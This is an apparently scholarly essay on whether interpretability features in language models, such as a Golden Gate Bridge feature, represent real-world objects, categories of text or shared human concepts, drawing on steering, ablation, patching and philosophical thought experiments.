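In *MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Encode Visual but Not Lexical Representations*, Dirani and Pylkkänen (2023) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to try to separate these possibilities in people. Twenty-five people saw 16 things, each as a picture and as a written word, and judged whether each was living. The researchers trained classifiers to identify which word a person was reading from the MEG signal, then tested them on the signal for pictures. The classifiers performed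 above chance on activity from about 250 to 600 milliseconds after the picture or word appeared, so pictures and words produced some activity in common.

Dirani and Pylkkänen used representational similarity analysis, which Opiełka and colleagues applied to attention heads, to find out what this common activity contained. They analyzed the distances between the 16 things inside the classifiers. These distances matched people's ratings of what the things are like and of how strongly people experience them by sight. They did not detectably match the ratings for experience by hearing or a measure of how common the words are.

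The shared activity thus seems to include something visual, even when a person is only reading. The activity didn't match a network's analysis of the pictures in the experiment, which counts against the idea that readers were just remembering those pictures. The evidence against verbal content is weaker, because word frequency is a poor measure of which word a person has in mind. Two completely different names can be equally common, so even if people silently named every picture, their brain activity might not match word frequency.

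Classifiers trained on pictures also did not perform above chance on words, so transfer worked in only one direction. Dirani and Pylkkänen suggest that these classifiers relied on visual details that reading does not produce. Anyone who trains a classifier on a network's activity should likewise test it in both directions. The researchers also acknowledge that activity might spread between verbal and visual representations without any representation common to both.

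The same possibilities apply to the bridge feature, but a tester can run checks on a network that can't be run on a brain. With autoencoders at several layers, the tester could show the model an unlabelled photograph of the bridge and check whether features for the words "Golden Gate" become active before the bridge feature does. The tester could then suppress those name features and show the photograph again. If the bridge feature stops responding, its response to the picture probably depends on the name.

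## Checking that the model itself uses the invariant feature

A feature can fire on the Golden Gate Bridge in every language and in photographs without affecting what the model does. The model never receives the autoencoder's output, so the autoencoder may have found information about the bridge that later layers don't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe cases like this in brains and in networks. Activity in many parts of the human visual system reveals the category of object a person is looking at, but only some of it predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

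### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when activity inside a language model represents a property of the input, such as whether a sentence has a singular subject. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding draws these criteria from widely shared views in the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

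Harding tests for information by training a probe to read the property off the activity for new inputs. To test for use, which an invariance test leaves out, researchers have to intervene. They change the activity so that it carries less information about the property, leave everything else in it alone, and see whether the model gets worse at its task. If h(s) is the activity on input s, g is a probe and a is the change, the condition is:

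H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the probe's answer is. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 99 per cent has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and one split evenly between "singular" and "plural" has 1 bit. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activity, so Harding requires the condition to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before.

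The model also has to get worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If researchers remove the information about grammatical number, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, its performance may have dropped, but it is still using information about number.

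A tester could ask the model in Chinese which city the Golden Gate Bridge is in, and suppress the bridge feature while it answers. If the model uses the feature, it should become less able to identify the bridge in the question. Its Chinese should stay fluent, because a loss of grammar would show that the intervention had damaged something else.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers can do the opposite and correct the activity, which should improve the output. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activity to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The Kinmen bridge, which has the same Chinese name as the Golden Gate Bridge, allows a similar test. If the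 model places the Kinmen bridge in California while the Golden Gate feature is firing, suppressing the feature should make the right answer more likely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network that compares its inputs. Part of it treats two different inputs as the same, which helps explain its wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, which makes claims about what an activity represents less general and less explanatory. The objection matters here because invariance is supposed to be general. A feature might fire in ten languages but affect the output only in English. Testers can address this by checking whether the model uses the feature in each surface form and on more than one task. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing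 that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. But a test based on Burge's account has to keep the criterion, because he ties representation to accuracy and error.

### Steering and ablation

The simplest intervention on a feature sets its activation to a chosen value c. In the notation of the autoencoder, the model's activity x becomes:

x′ = x + (c − f_i(x))·d_i

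Setting a feature's activation to a chosen value c is usually called steering, or ablation when c is zero. If a feature's highest known activation is 8 and it is inactive on a soup recipe, setting it to ten times that maximum adds 80·d_i to the model's activity at every token of the recipe, where d_i is the feature's direction.

When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The researchers had labelled both features only from the inputs that activate them, and then intervened on inputs where the features were inactive, so the results could have contradicted the labels.

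Templeton and colleagues steered the code-error feature in both directions. When they set it to three times its maximum activation on a correct program that adds 1 and 2, the model produced an error message saying that "+" cannot combine two integers, which is false in Python. When they set it to −5 times its maximum on the program with the misspelt variable "rihgt", the model output 3, as if the spelling were correct. With an extra prompt symbol at the end of the input, the model rewrote the program without the mistake, although this depended on the details of the prompt. They also set the addition feature to five times its maximum on a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

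These effects fit the labels well, but the steering values are far outside the normal range. Ordinary text does not push a feature to ten times its highest known activation, and ReLU prevents the encoder from producing negative activations. Steering at such values shows what a direction can do to the model, which may differ from what it does when the feature fires normally. The evidence for the addition feature is better because some of it was collected without steering. When the model had to run a program containing an addition function, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated influence on the output. For the bridge feature, the most direct way to check ordinary use would be to ablate it on texts where it fires strongly.

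Ablation can mislead too. After researchers remove part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so a small effect doesn't show that the model wasn't using the removed part. A large effect can be just as hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The immediate disruption happens partly because other circuits lose their normal input, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution.

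Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. An intervention that changes the output establishes relevance. To establish a role, researchers have to say beforehand what the component does and predict what an intervention should and shouldn't change if they are right. For example, reducing the activity of the Llama feature that fired on "coffin" changed the model's choice of word, so the feature was clearly relevant, but the effect had nothing to do with coffee, even though the feature's label suggested it would.

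### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same features in different languages. They prompted it in English, French and Chinese to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small". They then split its activity into features and estimated how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. This gave them a graph of influences from the words of the prompt to the word the model produced.

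The three graphs were very similar. In each, one group of features represented smallness, another represented the task of finding an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and led the model to "large", "grand" or "大". Of the 27 features in the groups shared by all three languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential features. So a feature can respond in every language but influence the answer much more in some than in others.

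The researchers next replaced each part of the computation separately.

| Part replaced | Where in the model | Replacement | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| operation | middle layers, at the end of the prompt | features for synonyms, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| operand | early features, at the word for "small" | features for heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
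| language | first few layers, at the end of the prompt | features for another language | the opposite of "small" in that language |

The first two swaps are the best evidence here that a model uses invariant features. The replacement features came from English prompts but also worked on French and Chinese prompts. If Claude had a separate set of features for opposites in each language, changing the English set should have had no orderly effect on its Chinese output.

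The main weakness is again that the intervention was so strong. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on the English synonym prompt. The answer changed at about four times that activation in all three languages, so the features worked about equally well in each. But needing such high activation suggests that these features are only part of what normally makes the model look for a synonym. The researchers also chose the operand features for their large influence on the answer, and many other features seemed to respond just to the words "small" and "hot".

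To see how common such features are, the researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on many subjects into French and Chinese. They measured how much the features that fired in the two versions overlapped, for each pair of languages and each layer, using the same index as Karne. They compared this with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for the two pairs that do not share an alphabet, English and Chinese and French and Chinese. As with Karne's sentences, using translations may have raised the overlap.

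The shared features for largeness often acted more directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features. The researchers conclude that the features are multilingual but that English is the default output.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models have a space shared across languages in their middle layers, whatever the proportion of English in their training text. It traces poor performance in languages other than English partly to weak features in the late layers, which turn the shared content back into words. A middle-layer feature could therefore pass an invariance test in a language where the model uses it poorly. Ablating the feature in that language would then have little effect, even though the feature itself works.

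### Moving a concept without its language

Patching avoids extreme values by copying activity from one run of the model into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether a model can process a concept separately from its language. They gave the 32-layer model Llama 2 7B five examples of translated words, followed by a new word to translate. In one run it had to translate "book" from German into Italian, and in another "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activity at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

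| Layer at which they copied the activity | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the first rows, the copied activity contains nothing specific to the task, so the answer stays the same. From layer 12 it carries the output language, and a few layers later it carries the concept as well. The middle row shows that a patch can change the language without changing the concept.

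To change the concept but not the language, Dumas and colleagues copied the activity at the word being translated, in all layers from a chosen one onwards. The model then gave "book" in Chinese, as long as the copying started at layer 15 or earlier. But this doesn't yet show that the concept is independent of language, because the model might have represented a German-specific concept of "book" and then translated it into Chinese.

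Their next test distinguishes the two possibilities by averaging. Suppose the activity for a word is the sum of a part for the concept, z_C, and a part for the language, z_L. The average over k languages is then:

z_C + (z_L1 + z_L2 + … + z_Lk)/k

Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's representations of a word over five source prompts, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the probability of the right Chinese word went up. If each language represented "book" in its own unrelated way, the average would be a jumble and the translation should suffer. Averaging instead preserves the concept and mixes only the language parts.

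They compare the improvement to a majority vote. German "Kiefer", for example, means both "pine" and "jaw", but its Spanish and Russian translations share only the intended meaning, so averaging across the languages would strengthen that meaning. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not produce this improvement. The same pattern appeared in models from several other developers and in Aya 23, which was built to be multilingual.

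The result rules out a separate, unrelated code for every language. The model could still be turning every word into something like its English equivalent, because the average of five versions of English "book" would also be usable. The words were simple, mostly names of things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test words without a close equivalent in other languages, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

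A model could translate well just by having features for sets of words that are translations of each other. Dumas and colleagues went somewhat beyond translation by inserting the averaged activity into a prompt that asks for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. Whatever the activity represents, the model can use it both to name a thing and to describe it.

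### Whether the feature belongs to the model or to the autoencoder

Dumas and colleagues copied the model's own activity, so their result does not depend on an autoencoder, whereas a claim about the bridge feature does. Autoencoder training starts from random numbers, which are determined by a number called the seed. If a different seed gives different features, the feature that passed the invariance test may be partly an accident of training.

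Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure how far features recur. They pair each feature of one autoencoder with a feature of another, trained on the same data with a different seed, and choose the pairing that gives the highest average similarity:

consistency = average of |cos(d_i, d′_i)| over all pairs

Here d_i and d′_i are the directions of the two features in a pair. On the activity of language models, autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features scored about 0.80. The same score would result if four fifths of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest not at all, or if every pair differed by about 37°, so it doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the features recur.

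Autoencoders that rely on a sparsity penalty, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, seem to be less consistent. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 30 per cent of the features overlapped between runs. They also made artificial data from 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space, with three active at a time. Autoencoders without the penalty recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for those with it. On real data, consistency also depends on how often a feature fires, so an average over a whole autoencoder is a poor guide to the consistency of a feature for one landmark.

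Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that earlier studies found both the directions and the activations can change from run to run. This affects an invariance test because its results are activations. The bridge feature from one run might fire on 80 per cent of the descriptions that omit the name, while its closest match from another run fires on only 30 per cent. The model would be the same in both cases, so the difference could not come from what the model represents.

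Hu and colleagues cite a finding that single features can be unstable across autoencoders while the subspaces they span (all the combinations of their directions) stay much the same. Suppose one autoencoder has two features at right angles, one for the bridge and one for San Francisco, and another has two features in the same plane, each turned by 45°. No feature in the first would have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the second, yet both pairs could describe exactly the same activity. The invariance claim should then be about the plane.

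A tester should therefore train several autoencoders with different seeds, find the closest match to the feature in each, and repeat the invariance test with the same items and threshold rule. If the results vary widely, the tester can look for a subspace that does better, or do without an autoencoder. For example, subtracting the model's average activity on texts about the Bay Bridge from its average on similar texts about the Golden Gate Bridge gives a direction that does not depend on any seed.

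Steering partly answers the worry about the autoencoder, because it changes the model's own activity and the model's later layers produce the effect. But the invariance test reads the feature through the encoder's vector W_i, while steering adds the decoder's direction d_i. Training encourages the two to work together, but they need not point the same way. Even if W_i picks out the bridge in every language and adding d_i makes the model write about the bridge, a tester may still not know whether later layers rely on the activity that W_i detects. Ablation and patching on the same items as the invariance test would connect the two results.

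### Text at both ends

Testing how the model uses a feature can rule out some interpretations that an invariance test leaves open. If the feature represents a word string, ablating it should affect the model only where that string matters. If it represents a translation class, ablation should interfere with recognising or translating the name, but should not affect answers to questions that describe the bridge without naming it. If it represents the bridge, those answers should get worse too. But they should also get worse if the feature represents texts about the bridge, since the model's answers depend on what kind of text it is continuing.

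Williams explains why evidence of use is easier to interpret in animals. Rats have place cells, each most active when the animal is in a particular location. The connections between the cells mirror the distances between the locations, and according to several models of navigation, a rat uses this correspondence to find the shortest route to a goal. The rat's success depends on where things are in the room. The inputs, outputs and most of the training signals of a text-only model are text, so its success may depend only on which words usually follow which.

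Harding's criteria can show that a model uses a feature to answer questions about the Golden Gate Bridge, in Chinese as well as in English. But ablation does not settle whether answering those questions is a task about a bridge or about text. Harding deliberately does not address this question. She lets the researcher choose the task, and notes that all the properties she discusses can be understood as properties of language.

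## Deciding between things and abstract categories of text

Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature passes every test. It fires on texts that native speakers of ten languages wrote independently, on misspellings, on descriptions that omit the name, and on photographs taken from beneath the roadway. It does not fire on the Bay Bridge, the Kinmen bridge or the red bridge in Lisbon. Ablating it makes the model worse at answering questions about the Golden Gate Bridge in every language.

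Dretske's argument about perception seems to apply directly to the feature. The inputs share no token, spelling or grammar, so no surface property explains why one feature responds to all of them. But they do have a common cause, a steel bridge in California, so the natural conclusion is that the feature represents that bridge.

Two other explanations fit the same results. The feature could represent a class of texts and expressions that people use in the same way (the textual-category reading). It could also represent people's shared idea of the bridge, or their common beliefs about it (the human-concept reading).

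### How a pattern of use can cross languages

A bridge's name tends to appear near certain other subjects. The table gives invented figures for how many of ten typical mentions occur near talk of photographs, fog or commuting.

| Name | Photographs | Fog | Commuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge, in English | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Golden Gate Bridge, in Chinese | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Bay Bridge, in English | 1 | 1 | 8 |

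If we treat each row as a vector, the English and Chinese names of the Golden Gate Bridge have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they share no characters. The English names of the Golden Gate Bridge and the Bay Bridge have a similarity of only 0.31, even though both contain the word "Bridge". A feature that responds to the pattern of use that the English and Chinese names share would fire on the Chinese name but not on "Bay Bridge", as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself should.

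The comparison depends on an existing match between the English and Chinese words for fog. But the same method can make that match too, because words for fog occur near words for mornings, ships and headlights in both languages. The whole vocabulary can be matched this way without linking any word to something outside the text.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models suggest a holistic picture of meaning, in which a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. On his version, two models capture a word's meaning similarly to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if their activation spaces otherwise differ completely. This could explain why the separate English, French and Chinese models that Zada and colleagues compared arranged sentences in partly similar ways.

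Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, and that they too belong to the network of similarities. He doubts that features such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader" make up the meaning of "king" in place of its nearness to "queen" and "prince". He thinks features make poor building blocks because an autoencoder with 34 million of them has far more features than a language has words, and a larger autoencoder may replace "blue" and "square" with a single feature for blue squares. On this view, the bridge feature's invariance means that many surface forms lead to one place in the network. Grindrod claims only that the holistic picture fits how language models work, not that it is correct.

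His examples also suggest that no single interpretation will fit every feature. In a random sample of 25 features from Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, some labels name things, such as salt, roofs and air-conditioning systems, while others name kinds of text, such as legal citations and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Labels can be wrong, as the coffee label was, but a feature for legal citations clearly could represent a category of text.

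The pattern of use also covers descriptions and pictures. A description of the bridge that omits its name tends to have the same continuations as a text that includes it. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models trained on images and text assign similar vectors to images and texts that occur together, so a photograph can belong to the category through its captions.

It is harder to rule out that a feature represents a textual category than that it represents a fixed list of surface forms (the disjunctive reading). The category is defined by a pattern of use, so it includes a new form once people use that form in the same way.

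### Whether the common-cause argument survives

Dretske claimed that the inputs share no identifiable physical property apart from their relations to other things. A pattern of use is such a relation, because it relates an input to other texts. His premise can therefore be true of the bridge feature even if its inputs have something in common besides the bridge.

Shared human concepts raise a different problem. A sentence about the bridge depends on the bridge only by way of what its writer believes:

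P(text | beliefs, bridge) = P(text | beliefs)

Once we know what the writer believes about the bridge, knowing its true state does not help us predict what they will write. A writer who has not heard that the bridge is closed will describe it as open. Statisticians say that the writer's beliefs "screen off" the state of the bridge from the text.

Light screens off an object in vision too, but the light varies from one view to the next while the object stays the same. If all writers share one concept of the bridge, that concept also stays the same. It is then like the eardrum of the listener with one good ear. Every sound passes through that eardrum, so adding more sounds could not show that the person hears trumpets rather than the eardrum. More languages may likewise fail to show that a feature represents a bridge rather than the concept of one.

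However, writers have different beliefs about the bridge. An engineer knows the tension in the cables, a child may think that the bridge is made of gold, and a reporter in 1936 would have described a bridge that nobody could cross yet. We group their ideas together largely because they all concern the same bridge. A tester can therefore vary the writers' beliefs as well as their languages. If the feature fires on all these texts, it does not represent one particular set of beliefs, for the same reason that it does not represent one particular spelling. Photographs help too, because a camera records the bridge whatever the photographer believes about it.

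Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the view that models represent things in the world. They doubt that an activation fails to refer to a thing just because the causal chain between them is long and runs through texts. They add that a state can represent a thing without being caused by it. For example, a barometer represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

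These points answer the objection that the bridge is too far away for a feature to represent it. They do not explain why the feature would represent the bridge rather than the texts or beliefs in between. The common-cause argument can rule out anything that varies between the inputs, such as spelling, but a pattern of use may stay as constant across them as the bridge does.

### The octopus with two cables

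In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus learns to answer a castaway's telegraph messages without ever having encountered a coconut. We can add a second cable connecting two castaways who write in Chinese. The octopus notices that one Chinese signal occurs with signals for climbing, drinking and cracking open, just as the English signal "coconut" does. Eventually a single state in its brain, K, responds to both signals.

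K is now invariant across languages. This shows that K is not tied to one signal, but it does not connect K to the fruit, because the second cable has not brought the octopus into contact with a coconut. So anyone who denied that the octopus represented coconuts when it had one cable has no reason to change their mind, and anyone who thought one cable was enough did not need the second.

Suppose next that no coconuts grow where the Chinese speakers live, but a different fruit does, which also grows high up, contains a drink and has to be cracked open. Their word for it could have almost the same pattern of use as "coconut", so K might respond to it as well. Each such response would be a mistake if K represents coconuts, but correct if K represents a textual category. As Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, different sets of things can stand in the same pattern of relations, so the pattern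 alone does not determine which of them a state represents.

A different change to the story favours the world. Suppose that all four castaways can see the same volcano, which is active on one day in five. On an active day, each cable mentions smoke with a probability of 0.8, and on a quiet day with a probability of 0.1. The two pairs never communicate with each other. Before any message arrives, the probability of smoke on the Chinese cable is:

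0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

If the English cable has already mentioned smoke, the probability that the volcano is active rises from 0.2 to 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67. The probability of smoke on the Chinese cable then rises to:

0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.57

The volcano explains why both pairs mention smoke on the same Tuesday, which a shared concept of smoke does not. An octopus could predict the messages better by continually estimating whether the volcano is active. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that a capable octopus, or a capable model, could form hypotheses about what produced the text it receives.

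They cite experiments by Adam Shai and colleagues as evidence that networks can do this. The researchers generated sequences from a process with hidden states, each of which made some outputs more likely than others. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict these sequences. The networks' activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. It also contained information about what might come after the next token.

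This is good evidence that prediction can lead a network to track something its input never states, but it doesn't show what that something is. The octopus could learn that smoke on one cable makes smoke on the other more likely without representing a volcano. A comparable test for a language model would use independent newspaper reports of one event, but a feature that links the reports might still represent only which reports tend to appear together.

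Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus. They consider Bender and Koller's case of a castaway who invents a catapult and describes it in messages. They think the octopus clearly carries information about the catapult if it can predict who will say what about it. But they find it unclear whether the octopus has an internal state for the catapult that affects its predictions, mirrors the catapult's structure or developed because it tracked the catapult.

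### Characters and planets that do not exist

A feature for Sherlock Holmes could be as invariant as one for the bridge. It could fire on his name in Chinese, a description of a detective in Baker Street and a drawing of a man with a pipe and a deerstalker hat. CLIP's "Spider-Man" neuron responds to both pictures and writing. But Holmes never existed, so he didn't cause the inputs about him. If stories and shared ideas can connect those inputs, they might also be enough to connect the inputs about the bridge.

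A defender of distal content can reply by pointing to hallucination. Somebody with a fever may see a cat on the bed when there is no cat, but we do not conclude from this that people who see real cats see only images in their own minds. A representation can lack an object while belonging to a type of state that normally has one, and perhaps the Holmes feature is like this.

The comparison is imperfect because a hallucination is a malfunction, whereas the Holmes feature fires when the model is working well. Real cats normally cause the kind of visual state that the feverish person has, but Holmes never caused anything. The reply is more convincing if it concerns the process that creates features instead of a single feature. Garson similarly attributed functions to a mechanism that all kangaroo rats share. If training creates features for individuals that texts discuss, and does so because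 many of them exist, the process might have the function of tracking real individuals even though some of the features have no object. But this assumes that the process has such a function, which the textual-category reading denies.

The planet Vulcan is closer to a hallucination than Holmes is, because many people who wrote about Vulcan believed it existed. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet inside Mercury's orbit was causing irregularities in Mercury's motion. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, until general relativity explained the irregularities without it.

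The human-concept reading easily explains a Vulcan feature, because people had a concept of the planet even though it didn't exist. But a defender of distal content can reply that Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan also had no object, and nobody infers from this that his thoughts about Mercury were only about a concept of Mercury. A Vulcan feature therefore does not refute the claim that the bridge feature is about a bridge. It does show that a perfect score on the invariance test is no evidence that the object exists.

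A tester could check whether the model distinguishes fictional people from real ones. If a separate feature marks Holmes as fictional, suppressing it might lead the model to discuss him as a real Victorian detective. This would show that the model treats fictional and real people differently, but writers also describe them differently, so we would expect the same result if the features represented categories of text.

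The model's words may also be about things that its features do not represent. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that we should judge a model's output by theories of linguistic meaning instead of theories of mental content. Words depend on an existing language, so a model can use them meaningfully even if it has no mental states that are about anything. He applies Gareth Evans's account of names, in which the producers of a naming practice deal with the named thing itself and consumers rely on the producers. On this account, a model can use the name "Golden Gate Bridge" as a consumer but not as a producer. If he is right, the model's true statements about the bridge are weaker evidence of what its bridge feature represents than they appear to be.

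### When Poland's capital moves

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it, so the actual capital is no longer the one people write about or believe to be the capital. An invariance test on a feature for the capital of Poland would give the same result the day after the move as the day before. But a feature that still leads the model to answer "Warsaw" would then be wrong if it represents the actual capital, and not if it represents what people write or believe.

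Williams worries that a match between colour words and the world may be a by-product of patterns in texts, and the same worry applies to dates. He describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found directions in language models along which the activity for different events follows chronological order. The models may represent when the events happened, or they may have captured only that texts often mention events from the same period together, a pattern that happens to match the calendar.

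To decide between such possibilities, Williams asks which correspondence explains the model's success at its task. He identifies the task from the model's history, as some philosophers do for animals. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit has lasted because those things were usually nutritious. A frog that catches something small and black with no food value has therefore failed.

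Pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, rewards the model for predicting text. A standard penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose that a text written after the move says that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. A model that gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11, while one that had somehow learned of the move, and so gave it 0.1, receives 2.30. Training on this text would push the second model towards the false answer.

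Developers usually train chatbots further on human ratings. Williams thinks this stage can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because it selects against false answers for being false. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion in the final version of their paper (February 2026). They set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In their summary of the paper, they say that training for factual accuracy is the most straightforward way for a model to meet the second condition. Such training preserves states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

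*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also starts from the history of selection but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. It says further training then shifts what the features represent towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in ratings of the model's answers. The Polish example supports this, because a rater who has not heard of the move will reward "Warsaw" as accurate.

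Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related objection. A frog whose fly detector keeps misfiring goes hungry regardless of what people think about flies, but a language model succeeds or fails according to people's judgments. He therefore concludes that the model is connected to the world only through those people.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to this sort of worry that people also rely on long causal chains. We learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams, instruments and other people's testimony, and nobody concludes that a student's thoughts about Carthage are really about the beliefs of historians. This is a strong reply to the claim that a human link in the chain always prevents a state from being about what lies beyond it, but it does not show that a particular feature is about something beyond that link. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept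 that models differ substantially from living things in depending completely on such links. The student can at least look at other cities, and could visit the ruins.

How raters do their work makes a difference to this dispute. The reward depends on the facts, and not only on what the rater already believes, if:

P(reward | answer, belief, fact) ≠ P(reward | answer, belief)

A rater who answers from memory rewards "Warsaw" whether or not the capital has moved. If it had moved to Kraków, a rater who checked a current government register would reward "Kraków" instead, so the fact would affect the reward despite the rater's earlier belief. It therefore seems too simple to say that further training always directs features towards the truth, or always towards human beliefs. Capitals are also an easy case to check because official decisions help make a city the capital, whereas somebody has to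 examine a bridge cable to find out whether it is sound.

Even if raters checked every fact, good answers would not settle whether a network's features represent things or abstract categories of text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent in matters concerning the world, at least as far as understanding goes, without having representations directed at the world.

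### Evidence that could separate the readings

Williams proposes an experiment that uses cases where text and the world differ. The city that texts mention most often with a country is not always its capital, and Sydney and Lagos may be examples. A model's activity could match the true pairs, such as Australia and Canberra, or the common pairs, such as Australia and Sydney. Researchers could adjust the activity in one layer to fit the true pairs more closely, separately adjust it to fit the common pairs more closely, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance.

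For a model that has only been pre-trained, performance would mean predicting likely text, not giving true answers, but the facts could still help. Williams imagines a model that continues a text in the style of someone bad at geography. The model might first work out the true capital and then change it to a plausible mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. If adjusting the activity to fit the true pairs improved prediction more, this would be evidence that the model uses the facts to predict text.

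Existing experiments come close to this test. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to their activity. Adding the same vector to the activity for China made "Beijing" more likely, although the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The model evidently uses a relation between countries and cities, but that relation exists both in texts and in the world.

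Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activity of two models. When they pushed the activity away from the city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing it towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams points out that neither model had been trained to give true answers, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as text. They also did not compare the map of coordinates with an alternative that arranges places by which names occur together.

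Board games offer evidence that prediction can produce more than word associations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in Othello. A probe classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Editing this activity changed the moves the model predicted. Every game starts with one of four moves. The researchers left games with one of these openings out of the training data, and the model did equally well on them.

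Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may be enough for world-directed content in such formal domains, though they are more tentative about this than about training for accuracy. But a list of Othello moves determines the position on the board, whereas texts about Poland can be out of date. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that the game's rules work rather like a grammar, permitting only some sequences of moves. The results show that the model tracks a structure behind the moves, but they cannot show what it would do if the text did not match the world.

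It would also help to test whether a model can correct its errors. Suppose a model searches the web and finds thousands of pages naming Warsaw as Poland's capital and one recent government decree naming Kraków. If it only repeated the most common pairing, it would answer "Warsaw". If it answers "Kraków" and also revises its answers to related questions in other languages, its answers depend on the quality of the evidence. A tester should check that the feature contributes to these revisions, because the model might be copying the name from the decree without using the feature.

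Even this would not rule out the human-concept reading, since a sensible person who read the same pages would also answer "Kraków". A harder test would use information that nobody has interpreted. For instance, a model could be given sensor measurements from the Golden Gate Bridge that indicate a damaged cable, while every text describes the cable as sound. If the model answers that the cable is damaged, and uses the bridge feature to reach that answer, the feature has contributed to a conclusion that differs from what people currently believe. A defender of the human-concept reading would then have to appeal to what people would believe if they had the measurements.

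Training can also reward outcomes in the world without anyone rating them. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the examples of Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from combinations of images, language, information about the robot's body and records of its movements. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the systems choose successful actions. A robot that reaches for a cup in the wrong place misses it, even if everyone believes the cup is there.

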